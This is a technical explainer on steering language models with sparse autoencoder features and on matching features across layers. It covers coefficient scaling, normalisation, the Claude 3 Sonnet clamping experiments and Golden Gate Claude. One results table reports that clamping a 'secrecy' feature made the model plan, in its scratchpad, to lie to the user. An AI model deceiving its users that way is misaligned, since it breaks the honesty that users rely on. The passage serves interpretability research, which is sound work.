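The extra term has nothing to do with the feature. Even without steering, when c equals fᵢ(x), the model receives x − e instead of x. The Claude dictionaries leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained, so the length of a typical error vector could be up to √0.35, or about 59%, of a typical activation vector's distance from the mean. If the model then writes something odd, it is hard to tell whether the feature or the missing error caused it.

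Papers don't always make clear which procedure they mean. *SAIF* (2025), which uses SAE features to steer how models follow instructions, writes the activation vector as reconstruction plus error, but describes steering as adding the scaled decoder direction to the SAE's output. Taken literally, this drops the error. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) spells out a procedure that keeps it:

1. Encode the activation vector.
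2. Add the desired change to the feature activations.
3. Decode the result.
4. Add the original reconstruction error.

Because the decoder is linear, the reconstruction cancels out of these steps, leaving the original vector plus the decoded change. For a single feature, the procedure is therefore the same as adding αdᵢ directly.

### What steering does to other features' readings

After additive steering, the pre-activation of any feature j in the same dictionary is

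wⱼ · (x + αdᵢ) + bⱼ = (wⱼ · x + bⱼ) + α(wⱼ · dᵢ)

Steering feature i shifts feature j's pre-activation by α(wⱼ · dᵢ), where wⱼ is feature j's encoder row and dᵢ is feature i's decoder direction. For a fixed α, this shift is the same on every text. Clamping feature i to c replaces α with c − fᵢ(x), so the shift varies with the text. If feature j's pre-activation stays below zero after the shift, the ReLU still outputs zero and feature j's activation does not change.

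In the two-dimensional example, d₁ = (1, 0), w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25). Compare what happens when each of the "cat" feature's two vectors goes into the activation vector:

- Adding d₁ raises the "cat" pre-activation by w₁ · d₁ = 1 and changes the "happy" pre-activation by w₂ · d₁ = 0.
- Adding w₁ raises the "cat" pre-activation by w₁ · w₁ = 1.5625 and changes the "happy" pre-activation by w₂ · w₁ = −0.9375.

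Adding the encoder row raises its own feature's reading more than adding the decoder direction does, even when the encoder row is scaled to norm 1 (the increase is then 1.25). But part of that increase comes from moving the vector away from "happy". Since w₁ = 1.5625d₁ − 0.9375d₂, adding the encoder row adds a large amount of "cat" and removes almost one unit of "happy". A researcher who judged steering only by the target feature's response would choose the wrong vector.

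The example shows why the decoder direction is the better choice when each encoder row responds mainly to its own feature, and so is nearly orthogonal to the other features' decoder directions. In a real dictionary, steering can still change other features' activations, because these dot products are rarely exactly zero and α can be large. As a rough estimate, if activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions and a typical norm of 64, an unrelated encoder row of norm 1 typically has a dot product of about ±0.016 with dᵢ. Steering with a coefficient of 32, half the typical norm, then shifts that row's pre-activation by about 0.5, which is as large as the biases in the example. In a dictionary with millions of features, this could change the activations of many of them.

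The encoder rows also provide limited information about the model, because they belong to the SAE and the model's later layers process the residual stream with their own weights. Even if steering left every other feature's reading unchanged, a later layer could respond to the added vector in a way the dictionary doesn't capture. The formula also takes dᵢ as given, so it can't show whether training produced a good direction.

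### Choosing the coefficient

A steering coefficient, like a feature activation, is only meaningful relative to some scale, usually the feature's maximum activation or the norm of the residual stream.

Zhang and colleagues steer with the vector α × (maximum activation) × dᵢ, where α is between −5 and 5. Setting α = 1 adds as much of the feature as the strongest natural example contained. This scaling adjusts for some features having much larger activations than others, but it makes the result depend on which texts the researchers searched for the maximum. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) takes the maximum over its own evaluation prompts and excludes the first position. Excluding that position can matter because Templeton and colleagues noticed several features that were strongly active on the marker at the start of a prompt, whatever the prompt was about.

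The same 2026 paper adds one, two and five times a feature's maximum activation, and warns that this isn't the same as setting the activation to those values. If a feature is already at 80% of its maximum, adding one maximum takes it to 180%, while clamping it to the maximum takes it to 100%.

The alternative is to scale dᵢ to norm 1 and choose α in proportion to the norm of the activation vectors. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured mean norms of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model at the layers it steered, so it used coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 is 29% of the mean norm in the Llama model but 0.6% in the Qwen model, so copying a coefficient from one model to another makes no sense.

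The right scale can shift even within one model. Qwen's mean norm was 1,577 on prompt tokens, including the fixed tokens of the chat format, but only about 840 on the tokens it generated. A coefficient of 1,000 was therefore about 63% of the mean norm on the prompt and 119% on the reply.

Neither scale measures how much steering a particular behaviour needs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. For one dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, they tested 100 features they had selected as relevant to refusal. Twelve did not reach the target at any coefficient up to 20, and the rest needed coefficients from 2 to 10. They did not scale the coefficients to each feature's maximum activation, so some of this fivefold range may come from the choice of scale.

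Khan and colleagues found that features whose decoder directions lay close to many others tended to reach the target at smaller coefficients, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55 for Gemma 2 9B, though only −0.16 to −0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their explanation is that adding αdᵢ also moves the vector along neighbouring directions, by about α times the cosine, and some of these neighbours promote refusal too. This is plausible, but the cosine between two decoder directions doesn't determine the shift in the neighbour's pre-activation. For "cat" and "happy", the cosine is 0.6 but the shift is zero, because the encoder row corrects for the overlap. If the explanation is right, a feature may need only a small coefficient because steering it moves the vector along several features' directions at once. Khan and colleagues left such side effects for later work.

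### Which tokens to steer

A researcher can steer every token, only the prompt tokens, or only the generated tokens. Templeton and colleagues steered every token, while Jedryszek and Crook steered only the generated tokens, with a fixed coefficient of 5.

When a model writes a reply, attention in its later layers copies information from the prompt's vectors. Steering the prompt changes those vectors, so the model in effect works from an altered version of the question. Steering only the reply leaves the model's processing of the question intact. However, steering that starts with the first generated token can't change that token, because the model predicts it from the last token of the prompt.

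### Negative values

A ReLU encoder can't output a negative activation, but a researcher can clamp the feature to a negative value or add a negative multiple of dᵢ. Either intervention contributes a vector pointing in the opposite direction from dᵢ.

A small negative coefficient removes some of a feature's contribution on tokens where the feature is active, but where it is inactive there is nothing to remove, and the steered vector moves into a region that the SAE's training never covered for that feature. For example, the text with "happy" at strength 1 and no "cat" gives x = (0.6, 0.8), and adding −2d₁ moves it to (−1.4, 0.8). The "cat" pre-activation falls from −0.5 to −2.5, but its activation is zero both times, and the "happy" activation doesn't change either. The encoder therefore gives the same output for both vectors, although they are two units apart, so all of the change would show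 up as reconstruction error.

Whether the opposite direction means anything thus depends on the language model and can't be determined from the SAE alone. In some cases it apparently does. Zhang and colleagues looked for features related to personality traits, such as extraversion, by comparing sentences that described opposite behaviour. The features they found were mostly active at one end of a trait. When a feature clearly affected the output, positive coefficients strengthened that end and negative coefficients weakened it, or equivalently strengthened the opposite end. Personality traits are a favourable case, though, because they have two poles, unlike a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite.

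### Normalisation in later layers

The residual stream carries the added vector forward unchanged, but later layers don't read the stream directly. In most current models, each attention and MLP block first rescales its input vector to a standard length. If αdᵢ is orthogonal to x, the steered vector has norm √(‖x‖² + α²), and the rescaling shrinks everything that was in x by the factor

‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + α²)

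With the Qwen figures for generated tokens, ‖x‖ = 840 and α = 1,000, the steered vector is about 1.56 times as long as the original. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* measured a ratio of 1.57. After rescaling, the original content is 64% of its former size. Strong steering therefore adds the feature and shrinks everything else that the later layers use, including information about grammar and the user's question.

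The rescaling also makes the effect of α nonlinear. At the steered layer, doubling α exactly doubles the shift in every pre-activation. In a later block's rescaled input, the dᵢ component can't exceed the standard length, so beyond some point increasing α mostly shrinks the other components. If α were very large, later blocks would receive nearly the same vector for every token, which may partly explain why extreme steering makes models repeat themselves.

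### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments

Most later work on steering with SAE features refers back to the 2024 experiments by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet. They called their method clamping, and their methodological appendix| gives the procedure:

1. At the middle layer, split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error.
2. In the reconstruction, set the chosen feature's activation to a fixed value.
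3. Add the unchanged error and run the remaining layers on the result.
4. Do this for every input and at every token position.

The fixed value was a multiple of the feature's highest activation over the SAE's training data, typically between −10 and 10 times that maximum. The steering experiments used Claude's chat format, but the training data contained no conversations in that format, so "10 times the maximum" means 10 times the highest activation on other kinds of text.

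| Feature | Clamped to | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't |
| Addition | 5× | Gave 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Secrecy | 5× | Planned, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2× | Revealed a word it had been claiming to forget |
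| Assistant persona | −2× | Answered questions in a more human-like way |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

Researchers interpreted these features from the texts that activate them, then steered mostly in contexts where the features were inactive. The results therefore test the interpretations, because a feature could respond reliably to bridges without affecting what the model writes. When a feature is inactive, clamping it is the same as adding a fixed multiple of its decoder direction, as derived earlier.

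The most detailed case is a feature for errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. When the prompt contained correct Python code, clamping the feature to 3 times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a nonexistent error. When the code contained the misspelling, clamping the feature to −5 times its maximum made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug. With the same negative clamp and an extra Python input marker at the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. Templeton and colleagues caution that this last result depended on the details of the prompt.

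Steering in both the positive and negative directions gives better evidence than steering in either alone. A large vector in almost any direction might disrupt the model enough to produce an error message, but the opposite vector is much less likely to make the model overlook a real error. The feature covers a variety of errors, though not necessarily all of them, and Templeton and colleagues suspect there are many other features for code errors.

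They usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically wrote nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suggested that such high values were needed because they changed one feature at a time, when several related features would normally be active together. For example, on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were the Golden Gate Bridge feature and others for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. Clamping only the first leaves out the other four. They did not test this explanation in the paper. If it is right, the steered vectors were unlike any that the model produces on its own.

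### The comparison with probe directions

Templeton and colleagues also asked whether a simpler method would find equally useful directions. They chose seven features that had steered the model successfully and that they could find from one or two positive and negative example texts. For each feature, they averaged the middle-layer activation vectors on the last token of the positive examples and subtracted the same average for the negative examples. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations, adjusting the multiple by hand until it had an effect without producing nonsense.

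In two of the seven cases, gender bias and agreement, the difference vector steered about as well as the feature. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the feature was useful.

The comparison favours the features in two ways. Feature steering was already known to work in all seven cases, so the comparison left out any where it fails. The difference vectors also came from only one or two examples of each kind, which made them especially likely to include unrelated concepts. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that, with more examples, other methods may work as well as features or better. They expect features to be useful mainly for revealing directions that nobody had thought to look for.

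They also say that they hadn't rigorously compared feature steering with other steering methods, and that they aimed to check that features have the expected causal effects, not to steer as well as possible. They did not claim to have shown that any feature is useful for safety. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, describes the experiments as qualitative.

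The Claude examples were also hand-picked, so they don't show what share of a dictionary's features would steer the model as their descriptions suggest. Jedryszek and Crook tested randomly chosen features, though in a tiny model, Pythia-70M. They took 300 features from a standard TopK SAE and steered each on three prompts with the same coefficient. A language model judged the steered text to be more related to the feature's description than the unsteered text in only 57 of 900 cases, or 6.3%. Some of those features might have worked with a better coefficient, and features of a larger model might be easier to steer.

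### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if asked how to spend $10. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reports asking for names for a pet pelican. The model first suggested "Golden Gate", after the bridge's striking orange colour.

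Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor trained it on new data, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The edit was precise in that it changed one feature's contribution at one layer, but its effect on behaviour was less precise, since the bridge appeared in replies to most questions, whether or not it was relevant. Anthropic warned users that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways. The push along the direction is constant, so the model gets the same push for a question about pelicans as for one about San Francisco. The demonstration clearly showed that the direction affects what the model writes, but getting the model to mention the bridge only when it is relevant would take more than the direction and a coefficient.

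## Why an index names different features at different layers, and how features are matched

The number 31,164,353 identifies the Golden Gate Bridge feature in only one dictionary, which Anthropic trained at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE trained at the next layer might also learn a feature for the bridge, but it would almost certainly have a different number, and feature 31,164,353 in that SAE would be about something else.

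SAEs for GPT-2 small provide real examples. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared dictionaries from all twelve layers of the model, writing each feature as layer/index. The label of feature 2/4867 is about negative attributes or actions, while the label of 6/4867 is about the word "and". A feature for panic, meanwhile, appears at six consecutive layers under six unrelated indices:

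| Feature | Label | Correlation with its match at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0/21891 | Panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1/19235 | Intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2/20272 | The word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3/18762 | Fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4/17895 | Urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5/21017 | The concept of panic | 0.96 |

### Reordering a dictionary changes nothing

Take any SAE and shuffle its features, keeping each encoder row, encoder bias and decoder direction together. If P is the permutation matrix for the shuffle, the new weights are

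Wₑ′ = PWₑ, bₑ′ = Pbₑ, W_d′ = W_dPᵀ

The ReLU treats each feature separately, so the new feature activations are f′ = Pf, the old numbers in a new order. The reconstruction is

x̂′ = W_dPᵀPf + b_d = W_df + b_d = x̂

because Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. The squared error stays the same, and so does the L1 penalty, which is a sum over features. JumpReLU SAEs have the same symmetry if each threshold moves with its feature. So do TopK SAEs, since the k largest pre-activations are the same in any order. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. In the two-dimensional example, "happy" could be feature 1 and "cat" feature 2 without changing a single reconstruction.

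A dictionary of 16,384 features can be ordered in 16,384! ways, a number with about 62,000 digits. The loss is the same for every order, so the order depends on the random starting weights and on chance events during training. Two SAEs that start from different random weights can't be expected to have the same order, even if they learn exactly the same features.

Suppose that two dictionaries of m features do match perfectly, one to one, but in independent random orders. Each feature has a 1/m chance of having the same index in both. The expected number of shared indices is therefore m × 1/m = 1, whether the dictionaries have 16,384 features or 34 million. There is about a 37% chance that no index agrees at all. (An SAE that starts from another SAE's finished weights, as in fine-tuning, is an exception, because it can keep the original order.)

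In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) tested whether an index names the same feature at adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B. They paired features by index and measured the squared distance between their weights. The distances were high for every type of weight, and lower when they paired the features by similarity instead.

### The full name of a feature

Because an index means nothing by itself, the full name of a feature has five parts:

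- **Model.** This includes the version, since a base model and its chat version have different activation vectors.
- **Layer.** Conventions differ here. In Balcells and colleagues' notation, layer 4 means the activation vector entering layer 4, but Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs use the vector leaving the layer.
- **Site.** Each layer has several places to train an SAE, including the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.
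- **Dictionary.** Gemma Scope offers several SAEs at the same site, with different sizes and sparsity. One of those for layer 20 has about 16,000 features, of which 71 are active on an average token.
- **Index.** This is the feature's position in that dictionary.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) uses names such as 24/res/14548 for feature 14,548 in the layer 24 residual stream. Such a name is enough to identify a feature within a paper that uses one model and one dictionary per site, but not outside it.

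Using the wrong layer is an easy mistake to miss, because all residual-stream decoder directions in a model have the same number of entries. A program that looks up an index in the wrong layer's SAE will run normally but steer with an unrelated direction. Using an SAE from the wrong site is sometimes easier to notice. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B use vectors of 2,048 entries, while the residual stream has 2,304, so adding an attention SAE's decoder direction to the residual stream would fail.

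### Why a feature may have a counterpart at the next layer

Permutation symmetry affects only how features are numbered. Even if two layers had identical features, their indices would not match, so mismatched indices are not evidence that the features differ. Whether a layer 12 feature has a counterpart at layer 13 depends on the model and the two SAEs.

We can expect many features to have counterparts at other layers, because whatever is in the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. If layer 13 writes nothing along the "cat" direction, an SAE trained on the residual stream after that layer could learn nearly the same decoder direction as one trained on the stream before it.

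A feature's encoder row is more likely to change between layers than its decoder direction, since each layer may add new concepts that the row must not respond to. This may be why Balagansky and colleagues got poor results when they matched features between layers 19 and 20 by encoder weights alone. Matching by decoder directions alone worked about as well as using both.

There are also several reasons why a counterpart may be missing:

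- The layer may have computed a new concept, for example by combining the current token with information that attention copied from earlier tokens.
- It may have written the negative of an old direction and cancelled it.
- It may have moved a concept to a different direction.
- The model may not have changed the concept at all, but the next SAE may have split its feature into several, merged it with another, or failed to learn it.

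### What counts as the same feature

Feature matching means pairing features from two dictionaries that appear to be the same. There are three main criteria:

- **Direction.** The two decoder directions have a high cosine similarity.
- **Activation.** The two features are active on the same tokens, with correlated strengths.
- **Effect.** Steering with either feature, or removing it, changes the model's output in the same way.

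Matching features by their activations can give a different result from matching them by their decoder directions. Suppose a layer removes "cat" from the direction (1, 0) and writes it at the same strength along (0, 1). The "cat" features before and after the layer are active on exactly the same tokens, with a correlation of 1, but their directions have a cosine of 0. Adding the old direction after that layer would do little to steer the model toward cats if the later layers read only the new one.

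Something similar may happen at the start of GPT-2 small. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature as unmatched if no decoder direction at the next layer had a cosine of at least 0.3 with its own. Between layers 0 and 1, 86.8% of features were unmatched, compared with 16.0% between layers 1 and 2. Between later layers, 60–70% of features persisted.

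Balcells and colleagues used SAEs from the same release but matched features by correlation, requiring at least 0.95. More than half of the features at each layer had no match, and this share rose to 80% in later layers. These percentages can't be compared with those from matching by direction because the thresholds are too different. A cosine of 0.3 is lenient, only about three times the average for random pairs. The methods also differ on where features change most, which is at the first layer when matched by direction and in later layers when matched by correlation.

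A likely reason is that layer 0 in these SAEs is the token embedding, before any layer has processed it. If the first layer rewrites each token's embedding along new directions, a feature for "panic" at layer 1 will be active on the same tokens as the one at layer 0 but have a different decoder direction.

The correlation between two features also doesn't reliably show how much one affects the other. Balcells and colleagues removed one feature at a time, kept the reconstruction error, and measured how much a feature at the next layer changed. More strongly correlated pairs showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. One reason may be that some features are redundant. If two features at layer 4 can each activate the same feature at layer 5, removing either one may change nothing, even if the correlation is strong.

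This experiment tests whether the earlier feature causes the later one, not whether both have the same effect on the output. Even a well-matched pair may affect the output by different routes. Cho and colleagues found that removing features that detect a single word usually made the model less likely to predict that word. In early layers the removal disrupted the layers that followed, and in late layers it changed the output directly.

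Labels can be wrong, which makes them an unreliable shortcut for matching features. GPT-3.5 labelled feature 0/60 in GPT-2 small as being about padding or cushioning, and its match at layer 1 as being about flat objects used for writing, gaming or medicine, although the two features had a correlation of 0.99. Balcells and colleagues looked at the texts and found that feature 0/60 detects the words "pad" and "pads".

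### Matching by activations in GPT-2 small

With 24,576 features at each layer, Balcells and colleagues had about 600 million possible pairs for every two adjacent layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and computed four measures for each pair:

- **Pearson correlation** between the two feature activations.
- **Jaccard similarity**, the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
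- **Sufficiency**, how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.
- **Necessity**, how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

For the last three, they counted a feature as active only at 20% or more of its maximum activation.

The measures can give very different values for the same pair of features. If the earlier feature is active on 100 tokens and the later one only on 50 of those, the Jaccard similarity and the sufficiency are both 0.5, but the necessity is 1. A later feature that is a more specialised version of an earlier one should produce this pattern. For example, feature 2/24349 responds to the word "evidence" in law, economics and science, while 4/8314 responds only to evidence in court.

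Balcells and colleagues matched features in adjacent layers using a correlation threshold of 0.95 and sorted them into three groups. A feature passes through if it has a match at the next layer, disappears if it doesn't, and is new if it has no match at the previous layer. They adjusted the threshold until the labels of randomly chosen pairs near it seemed to mean the same thing. The share of features that pass through therefore depends partly on that judgement, and would have been higher with a lower threshold.

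Some new features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia resembled an AND gate, because it was active almost only when two layer 1 features were both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A layer 1 feature for the word "Life" resembled an OR gate, because it was almost always active when either of two layer 0 features was active, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "Half-Life". The necessity or sufficiency was at least 0.999 in each case. These co-occurrence statistics don't prove that the model computes the later feature from the earlier ones.

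Balcells and colleagues tested whether features disappear because the next layer's SAE fails to learn them. If so, a missing feature's direction should appear in that layer's reconstruction error. They projected the error onto the decoder directions of features that had disappeared and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. Splitting or merging fits the result, because a concept that the next SAE rebuilds from several other features would leave nothing in the error.

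The main weakness of matching features by their activations is that it needs a lot of text. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together on ten tokens or fewer, too few for a reliable correlation. Rare features are the hardest to match this way, and they may be the ones a researcher most wants to steer with.

### Matching by weights in Gemma 2 2B

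Balagansky and colleagues' method, SAE Match, needs no text. It compares the SAEs' weights and looks for the one-to-one pairing of features that gives the smallest total squared distance. For decoder directions aᵢ at one layer and bⱼ at the next, it chooses a permutation π to minimise

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_π(i)‖²

Trying every permutation would be impossible, but this is a standard assignment problem with efficient algorithms.

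Parameter folding builds each feature's JumpReLU threshold θ into its weights before matching. It divides the encoder row and bias by θ, multiplies the decoder direction by θ, and sets the threshold to 1. As with rescaling by the decoder norm, the reconstruction doesn't change. Folding is meant to account for scale, since activation vectors grow from layer to layer and the thresholds grow with them.

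Expanding the squared distance shows what folding does to the matching of decoder directions:

‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² = ‖aᵢ‖² + ‖bⱼ‖² − 2aᵢ · bⱼ

Every permutation uses each vector once, so the squared norms always add up to the same total, and the best permutation is the one with the largest sum of dot products. After folding, each dot product is the cosine multiplied by both thresholds, so pairs with high thresholds count for more. If all features within a layer had the same threshold, folding wouldn't change the pairing of decoder directions.

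The evidence that folding helps is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues report a lower squared distance with folding, but they measured that distance on the folded weights, where folded matching minimises it by design. Their better evidence is that a language model judged more of the matched features to have similar labels with folding. In a later test on layers 14 and 15, Laptev and colleagues found that folding made almost no difference to the pairing, though it helped convert activations from one layer's scale to the next.

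The label comparisons covered 100 chains of matched features. The judge rated almost no pairs in the first ten layers as having the same meaning, but the share rose after that. When Balagansky and colleagues matched features from layer 10, 12 or 20 directly to later layers, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Combining the adjacent-layer pairings worked about as well as direct matching over short distances, then got worse.

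The poor results in early layers contrast with those of Cho and colleagues, who used SAEs of the same size on the same model. Under their cosine threshold, 82.8% of features had no match between layers 0 and 1, and 51.9% had none between layers 1 and 2, but the share was below 5% for later layers. A lenient threshold and unreliable labels could explain much of the difference. Cho and colleagues also found that pairs of features with unusually similar directions had more similar labels. In Gemma 2 2B, the average label similarity was 0.61 for these pairs and 0.32 for the comparison pairs.

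Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the uneven sparsity of the early SAEs. The average number of active features is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar sparsity, the matched features predicted the next layer's activation vectors better. But uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the average stays between 68 and 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, where the judge still found almost no matching labels. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features may respond to several things at once, which would make them hard to label.

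Sparsity affected matching in later layers too. Balagansky and colleagues compared five levels of sparsity at layers 20 and 21, and matched features gave the best predictions at about 70 active features per token. With fewer, the SAE rebuilt the activation vector poorly, while above 100 features were harder to match accurately and the wrong matches added noise.

To test matching on the model's output, they skipped a layer by encoding the activation vector with one layer's SAE, reordering the feature activations to follow the matching, and decoding them with the next layer's decoder directions. From layer 10 onwards, this only slightly worsened the model's predictions. A random pairing would presumably have done much worse, so the matches are meaningful. However, decoding with the original layer's own directions, without matching, worked at least as well, so the test mostly confirms that neighbouring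 layers have similar activation vectors.

SAE Match also has to pair each feature with exactly one feature in the next layer. If one layer has separate features for "sheep" and "lamb" and the next has a single feature for both, one of the two must be paired with a different feature. A large distance between paired features can indicate a bad match, but Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one matching doesn't suit every feature.

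### Tracing a feature to its source

Laptev and colleagues dropped the one-to-one requirement of permutation matching. They match each feature to whichever feature elsewhere has the most similar decoder direction, so several features can share a match. On layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, this simpler method predicted the next layer's activation vectors better than permutation matching did.

They also match backwards, to find out where a feature came from. For each residual-stream feature, they look for the closest match in the previous residual stream, in the layer's MLP output and in its attention output. The combination suggests an origin:

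| Match in previous stream | Match in MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Not close | Translated: carried over from the previous layer |
| Close | Close | Processed: carried over and modified |
| Not close | Close | Newborn: created at this layer |
| Not close | Not close | Unexplained |

To check these categories against the model's activity, Laptev and colleagues took tokens from web text, children's stories, mathematical writing and Python code. For each active feature, they recorded which of its matches were also active. The cosine similarities agreed well with these activation patterns. For example, when a feature's MLP match was active but its residual match was not, the feature tended to have high similarity to the MLP output and low similarity to the previous stream.

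The pattern was unstable in layers 0–5 and steadier in layers 6–15. From layer 16, a growing share of features came only from the previous stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP. But the most common category overall was "from nowhere", in which none of a feature's matches were active. Either many features have no simple predecessor, or the method often fails to find one.

They then tested for causation at layers 6, 12 and 18 by removing a feature's match and checking whether the feature itself switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so the similarity ranking helps predict which matches have a causal effect. In most cases, though, the feature switched off only when they removed all of its active matches together. The GPT-2 experiment showed the same redundancy, which means that suppressing a single feature may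 not suppress the concept.

### Drift along a chain

Laptev and colleagues join these matches into a chain, or flow graph, that follows a feature from the first layer to the last. One chain traces back from feature 24/res/14548, which responds to particle physics and the Standard Model. From layer 8 to layer 23, nearly all of the residual-stream features in this chain have labels about particle physics. The match at layer 6 is about detecting dark matter, the one at layer 2 is about data from surveys and observations, and the one at layer 0 is about neglect or care in family relationships.

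This last label may be wrong, but some drift is expected anyway. If each link has a cosine of 0.9 and the changes are in unrelated directions, the cosine between the two ends is roughly the product of the links' cosines, which is 0.59 after five layers and 0.12 after twenty. A chain of close matches can therefore connect two nearly unrelated directions.

Some links in the particle physics chain are much weaker than that. The layer 7 feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with its match at layer 6, but 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets. Laptev and colleagues interpret this as the MLP adding the idea of measurement to an existing physics feature. Given the low similarity to the layer 6 feature, ending the chain at layer 6 and treating the layer 7 feature as new would be equally reasonable.

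Features can also be followed across layers by measuring how strongly one layer's features would activate those at the next. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) takes the dot product of each decoder direction with every encoder row at the next layer. This gives how much adding one unit of the direction would change each later pre-activation, ignoring how the layer itself responds to the addition. The paper then measures how much of a feature's total coupling goes to the five features it is most strongly coupled to.

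For ordinary SAEs on eight language models, the average share was only about 20–24%, but even that seems puzzlingly high. On GPT-2 small, if the 12,288 norm-1 encoder rows pointed in random directions, their small chance overlaps would add up to about 350, while five perfect matches would add at most 5. The comparison between methods is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

Kaneko and colleagues' method trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's, which raised the share on GPT-2 small from 21% to 50%. When a version of the method forced all layers to use the same encoder rows, the share was only 19%. Giving features a common index doesn't make them correspond, although there are more flexible ways to train a shared dictionary, such as crosscoders.

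With the new method, some features in GPT-2 Large had a clear successor at each of several layers. For example, a feature for positive evaluations could be followed from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Other features merged, and one for local syntax gradually lost its successor. One-to-one matching cannot represent these splits and merges correctly.

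### Steering with matched features

If a concept has matched features at several layers, a researcher can steer all of them. Laptev and colleagues first tried this to suppress a theme. They picked ten Gemma features related to physics, at layers 3 to 24, and used flow graphs to find more. They then prompted Gemma for the biggest problem in contemporary theoretical physics and had GPT-4o mini rate how much the continuation discussed scientific concepts and how coherent it was.

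Steering the larger set of matched features worked better than steering the original ten, and was less sensitive to the choice of steering strength. Steering at all layers up to a given layer also worked better than steering at that layer alone. The paper's proposed explanation is that many small changes distort the activation vectors less than one large change. Another plausible reason is that suppressing a feature at one layer leaves its other sources in place. These results come from one theme and one prompt, so it isn't clear how well they generalize.

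They also tried to promote the themes of anger, mental health, weddings and religion. Steering at several layers usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent.

Part of this effect may come from a larger total intervention. Adding 5 units of the same direction at each of eight layers adds up to about 40 units in the residual stream. Laptev and colleagues reduced the coefficient at later layers, in one version by a factor of e^(−0.05) per layer, but after twelve layers it is still 55% of its initial value. They tried a range of strengths, which helps, but they didn't match the total size of the intervention.

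Kaneko and colleagues control for dose more carefully by adjusting each method's strength until it changes the model's next-word probabilities by the same overall amount, measured by KL divergence. Steering GPT-2 small at all layers shifted a classifier's sentiment score by an average of 0.124 with ordinary SAE features and 0.167 with their method, which trains features to predict those in the next layer. Their method did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

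This suggests that better-aligned features help when steering at all layers, but the experiment doesn't test steering at a single layer, so it can't show whether steering at more layers is worthwhile. Each layer also passes only the SAE-style reconstruction to the next, without the reconstruction error. The reported gains are measured against a model running on these reconstructions, not the original model.

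Chains may help to explain unexpected steering results. Laptev and colleagues report that strong steering with 12/res/14455, a Gemma feature for London, produces text about fashion and exhibitions. When they traced the feature backwards, its matches in earlier layers had labels related to fashion. They take this as evidence that the London feature still contains some of that earlier meaning. They may be right, but London is also a centre of fashion, so the model could associate the two even if the feature contained none of the earlier meaning.

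### Using a direction at another layer

A decoder direction doesn't need a counterpart in the next dictionary to have an effect there. Suppose that a layer adds g(h) to an activation vector h. If a researcher adds αd before the layer, the vector that leaves it is

h + αd + g(h + αd)

Adding αd after the layer gives h + g(h) + αd instead. The difference is g(h + αd) − g(h), which is how much steering changes the layer's update g. If this difference is small, moving the intervention one layer later changes almost nothing. If the layer uses the concept in an important step, such as retrieving facts related to "London", steering after the layer does not affect that step.

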